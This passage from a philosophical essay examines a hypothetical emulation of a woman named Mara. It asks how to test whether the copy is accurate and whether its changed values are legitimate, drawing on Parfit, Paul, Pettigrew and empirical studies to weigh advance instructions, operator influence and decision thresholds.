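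Bradley and Saad argue that a benefit to one individual cannot make up for a wrong done to another, so treating the remaining emulation generously would not make up for wrongs done to the others. Carboncopies lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection as an ethical issue. This concern applies directly to experiments with coarser time steps, which would deliberately create instances that might be confused or in distress.

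If testers start extra instances, they can start as few as possible. Two groups of four give a standard error of about 0.5 points, which is precise enough to detect an effect of 1.9 points. Halving that error would take two groups of 16, or 24 more instances. Testers could also let every instance continue, or pause and store it, although storage only postpones the decision about whether it continues unless somebody has promised to restart it.

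### The reaction nobody can observe

Suppose Mara's emulation passes all the tests. It discounts at 5% before disclosure and 3.1% afterwards, responds to small pieces of news as she did, and produces brain activity that matches her recordings. These results would still fit two explanations. Mara might have become more patient on learning that she was an emulation, in which case the copy is accurate. Or she might have distrusted the backups and stayed at 5%, and a small copying error removed that distrust.

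The other evidence can make the second history unlikely. If Mara had trusted similar promises from banks and hospitals, and had predicted that she would trust this one, a fault that affected only her trust in backups would be a strange coincidence. But this assumes that her reaction to becoming an emulation would have fit the pattern of her other reactions. No test of the emulation can check that assumption, because a fault in this one reaction would affect every instance started from the scan.

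Mara can't check it either. If the scan destroys her brain, she never learns about the emulation, and if she survives, she learns that someone else is one. Testers could deceive her into believing that she was an emulation, but they would be observing a living woman's response to a false belief.

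## Whose judgment decides that a change is legitimate

Even if testers were certain that a copy was accurate, other people would still have to decide whether to accept what it now wanted. Suppose that two years after the scan, Mara's emulation no longer cares what happens to her children and grandchildren. It remembers them in detail and wishes them no harm, but it has stopped asking how they are and wants to spend her savings on running time. If the copy is accurate and the change is faithful, the only remaining question is whether the change is justified.

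The emulation could have lost interest in its family in several ways:

- It ran at ten times normal speed and experienced 20 years. It could call the family whenever it liked, but the slow conversations became a chore and it made friends among other emulations.
- The operator charged heavily for calls. Missing the family was painful, and eventually the emulation stopped missing them.
- The operator turned down a setting that controls attachment, because lonely customers complain more. A drug might have done the same to Mara.

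### What the original wrote down

Suppose that before the scan, Mara signed a document reserving her savings for her grandchildren's education and told the trustee to refuse if her emulation ever asked for the money.

Parfit (1984) imagines a young Russian nobleman in a similar position. He will inherit large estates in several years and, as a socialist, wants to give the land to the peasants. He signs a document that will do this automatically, which only his wife can revoke. Because his ideals may fade, he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to, and to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age, he changes his mind and asks her to revoke the document.

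Most people think that someone of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him. If a general orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to ignore any later order and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. A smoker who begs for the cigarettes that a friend promised to withhold is different, because addiction clouds his judgment, whereas the Russian's judgment is clear. Parfit thinks the Russian's wife can consider herself still bound only if she thinks she made her promise to a self who no longer exists.

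Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this reasoning also defeats the young man's plan. On Parfit's account, a promise binds only the self who makes it. If the middle-aged landowner is a different self, the young man had no right to give away the landowner's inheritance. Twenty years will have changed the wife too, so her younger self's promise may no longer bind her. If both have changed only partly, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his power to release her from it.

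Mara has a stronger claim than the Russian because her savings were already hers, while he was giving away land he did not yet own. She could put them in trust for her grandchildren, as any living grandmother can, without claiming authority over a later self. But Beck's objection applies to money the emulation earns afterwards, and to any instruction that it keep visiting the family.

Doctors face a related conflict when patients with dementia once asked not to be kept alive in that state but now enjoy music and gardening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes two influential answers. Ronald Dworkin gave priority to the earlier wishes once a patient could no longer act from conviction. Agnieszka Jaworska argued that if a patient still values things, such as her ties to her family, others should respect her present values even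 if she needs help acting on them. Mara's emulation can form values and act on them, so neither view would let her old instructions control its life.

Mara's love for her grandchildren could remain a reason to help them after her emulation has stopped feeling it. Dworkin similarly thought it made sense to preserve a boat for the sake of a dead sailor who had loved it.

### How much the original could foresee

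Mara's instructions carry less weight if she couldn't imagine the life they were meant to govern. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes what people care about and they can't know what it is like until they have it. Becoming a parent is Paul's main example. In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience*, Paul concludes that people who don't know what such an experience is like also don't know how it will change their preferences.

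The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects several replies. Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling already knows something about parenthood. Kind thinks someone with a good imagination can gradually work up to imagining parenthood, starting from babysitting. These replies are weakest for extreme changes such as gaining or losing a sense, and becoming software seems at least as extreme. Nobody has been emulated, so other people's reports cannot help either. In a Japanese article on mind uploading, Sato and Ota (2024) nevertheless think that a rational choice may be possible even if uploading inevitably transforms the person.

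Mara did not know what living as software would be like, but she did know her grandchildren and roughly what their education would cost. An instruction to pay for it is therefore more trustworthy than an instruction to ignore any emulation that has grown distant from them. She could also have told the trustee to judge a change of heart by its cause, and to accept it unless the operator had cut the emulation off from its family.

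### The emulation's own endorsement

Another approach is to ask the emulation whether, on reflection, it approves of the change. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call preferences about one's own preferences "meta-preferences". An example is the wish to be rid of a racist instinct. Many theories hold that a person's true interests are what she would want after rational reflection, with full information, enough time and no pressure. But Franklin and colleagues point out that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences. Someone who thinks her true preferences emerge in emotional moments would choose different conditions.

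This makes endorsement circular. Suppose a copying error removed both the emulation's concern for its family and its wish to have that concern. The emulation will find nothing to regret, however long it reflects. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have raised a similar problem about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. If a nudge leads people into an experience that changes their values, they may approve of the nudge only because their values have changed.

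An emulation's endorsement of its own changes is therefore weak evidence that the copy is accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of accurate emulations and 80% of faulty ones would endorse their changes. An endorsement would then multiply the odds that the copy is accurate by only 1.125, while a refusal would halve them. A refusal is more informative than an endorsement whenever most emulations of both kinds would endorse their changes.

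Testers can partly avoid this circularity by finding a judge the suspected fault has not affected. If the emulation changed after start-up, the operator could restart an instance from an earlier saved state, show it a record of the two years, and ask for its opinion. That instance would still share any fault present from the start. Only Mara's statements from before the scan are certainly free of copying errors, so they are worth keeping even if they should not bind the emulation.

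### Weighing past and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks which values a person should use when a decision will change her values. She could use the ones she has when she decides or the ones she will have when she feels the effects. Pettigrew proposes that she treat her past, present and future selves as a group and choose by a weighted average of their values.

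Suppose Mara, on a scale from 0 to 10, rated keeping the savings for her grandchildren at 10 and releasing them to the emulation at 2. The emulation rates the same options at 3 and 8. If Mara's values get weight p and the emulation's get the rest, then

value of keeping = 10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 7p

value of releasing = 2p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 6p

Keeping the savings for the grandchildren is better if p is above 5/13, or about 38%.

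But somebody has to choose p. Weighting by years of experience would increasingly favour the emulation, which at ten times normal speed would match Mara's 70 years in seven calendar years. The ratings also need a common scale, and Mara and her emulation may not care equally about what they each rate 10. Averaging doesn't protect against copying errors, because a faulty emulation's values would count as much as an accurate one's. It is most useful as advice to Mara before the scan, when she is deciding how much of her money to put in trust.

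### How the change came about

Mara's instructions rule out the emulation's request regardless of why its preference changed, and the emulation may endorse the change just as readily after any of the three histories. A standard based on the process that caused the change can distinguish between the three histories.

*1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) opens a series of essays by arguing that human values are malleable. The series later proposes judging a change in values by how it happened. In one example, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he listens for weeks until he loves it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but only because she joined a cult that used drugs and coercive persuasion. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate because he directed it himself and could have stopped at any point. Finley, who learned to love jazz from videos recommended by an algorithm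 that served a company's interests, is a less clear case.

An emulation that could always call its family is closest to Daniel's case, although it never set out to lose interest in them. Turning down the attachment setting resembles what the cult did to Elsa. Charging high prices for calls falls between the two, as Finley's case does, because the emulation could still call but the operator made calling much harder.

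Franklin and colleagues likewise argue that people have preferences about how their preferences form. They cite Colburn's view that hidden influences interfere with autonomy because they prevent people from correctly understanding why they want what they want. Learning and deliberately working on one's character are acceptable on this view, but manipulation and induced addiction are not.

Requiring people to direct every change themselves would be too strict. Nobody chooses to be bereaved, and few people choose to fall in love, yet both can alter what a person cares about most. Ammann offers the proposal as a starting point and accepts that it will sometimes rule out good changes. Parenting and education, which Ammann wants to examine next, are hard cases because adults constantly shape children's values.

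### Preferences adapted to bad conditions

Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person has come to want less because she can get less. Jon Elster's example was the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. An emulation that could not afford to call its family might similarly stop caring because caring hurt, and could then sincerely say that it was content.

Operators would have unusual power to produce such preferences. An operator might set the price of calls, the emulation's running speed and much of what it saw, and the operator could earn more if the emulation spent its money on computing instead of relatives. A tester could check for adaptation by making calls free for several months and seeing whether the emulation's concern for its relatives returned, although the adaptation might already be permanent. The emulation should also have a safe way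 to change operators, so that it isn't afraid to complain.

Every emulation depends on an operator, so anyone who disliked an emulation's choices could call them adapted to that dependence. When an emulation's conditions are bad, it is better to improve them and postpone irreversible decisions in the meantime. Bad conditions do not entitle the family or anybody else to substitute their own wishes for the emulation's.

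### The judgment of people who knew the original

Mara's children might well say that the emulation is no longer their mother. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied such judgments by surveying 248 friends and family members, mostly spouses, of people with neurodegenerative diseases. They recruited the participants through online support groups. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Participants rated how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as honesty and loyalty, and 15 less moral ones, such as curiosity and humour. They also answered four questions about whether the patient still seemed like the same person.

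Participants rated how far the patient was "still the same person underneath" on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three diseases impaired daily life about equally. In a statistical model that included several symptoms, moral change was by far the strongest predictor of perceived identity change, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73. Language problems had a coefficient of 0.15, while memory loss, depression and changes in traits less related to morality had no measurable effect.

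Strohminger and Nichols surveyed relatives partly because people with dementia are often unaware of their illness, and memory loss makes it hard for them to compare their present and past selves. A faulty emulation might have the same trouble judging itself. But relatives have biases too. Those who felt abandoned may have judged both the patient's character and identity more harshly. Strohminger and Nichols compared models and found more support for perceived identity change damaging the relationship than for the reverse, but participants reported all the changes at one time, so the survey cannot establish which came first.

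The study suggests that Mara's family would be very sensitive to a loss of loyalty or generosity, but not that they could tell whether a copying error had caused it. They might have reacted the same way if the living Mara had stopped caring about them. They also stand to lose her savings. They would be more useful as witnesses to her past, for instance by recalling whether she lost interest in friends who moved away.

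### Lasting change or noise

People's moral judgments also vary over short periods for no obvious reason. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analyses the answers of 404 people who repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Answers varied most when a choice involved many competing considerations.

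Suppose Mara gave an uncharacteristic answer to a question about her family 20% of the time. One such answer from her emulation would mean little, but five in a row in independent sessions would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 cases. Testers could rule out this kind of noise fairly easily by repeating the question.

It would be harder to tell whether a lasting change was legitimate. Some participants based their later choices on fewer facts about the patients. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered most to them. Both explanations fit the same choices, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons as well. An emulation's reasons would also help, particularly if testers could check them. If it said that its grandchildren no longer needed money, for example, testers might be able to find out whether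 that was true.

### The costs of each mistake

An accurate copy thinks and feels as Mara would have. If others wrongly reject her, she loses her savings and perhaps control over her own life. Engineers might even treat values she acquired in an ordinary way as errors and change them. If others wrongly accept a faulty copy, Mara's money may go to purposes she never had, her grandchildren may lose what she meant to give them, and people may mistake the copy's wishes for hers.

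How sure people need to be depends on the relative size of these costs. Let p be the chance that an emulation meets the requirement for some right or role, R the cost of wrongly refusing it and A the cost of wrongly granting it. Granting it has the lower expected cost if (1 − p)A is less than pR, which means that

p > A/(A + R)

The table applies this rule to four decisions, with invented costs.

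| Decision | Requirement | Cost of wrongly refusing (R) | Cost of wrongly granting (A) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend its own earnings | It can understand and make the decision | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Control Mara's savings | The copy is accurate and its change is legitimate | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| Act as a grandson's guardian | It will look after him well | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Speak for Mara's values | It will report them accurately | 1 | 19 | 95% |

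An emulation's right to spend its own earnings should not depend on how closely it resembles Mara. Resemblance should matter if it claims her savings on the grounds that it is Mara or her rightful successor. Suppose a court starts with even odds that the emulation meets the requirement for controlling the savings, then sees evidence that is seven times as likely if the emulation meets the requirement as if it does not. The probability rises to 7/8, or about 88%, above the 60% threshold. If the court is less sure, it could release the interest and protect the capital while testers gather more evidence, so that a mistake either way would do less harm.

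An emulation that has stopped caring about its family would be a poor choice of guardian for the boy, even if the change was entirely legitimate. A slightly inaccurate copy that still loved him might be better. Refusing to appoint the emulation also does little harm if another suitable guardian is available. Whether the emulation itself needs a guardian depends instead on its ability to make decisions, and losing interest in its family does not show that it has lost that ability.

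Speaking for Mara's values requires accurate memory and honesty. Suppose she survived the scan but is now unconscious, and her doctors ask the emulation whether she would want treatment to continue. To answer, the emulation must set aside any values it has acquired since the scan. Even if it no longer cares about her grandchildren, it could truthfully tell the doctors that Mara would have wanted to live long enough to see them grow up. But a mistake could be fatal, and the doctors may have her written wishes to rely on instead.
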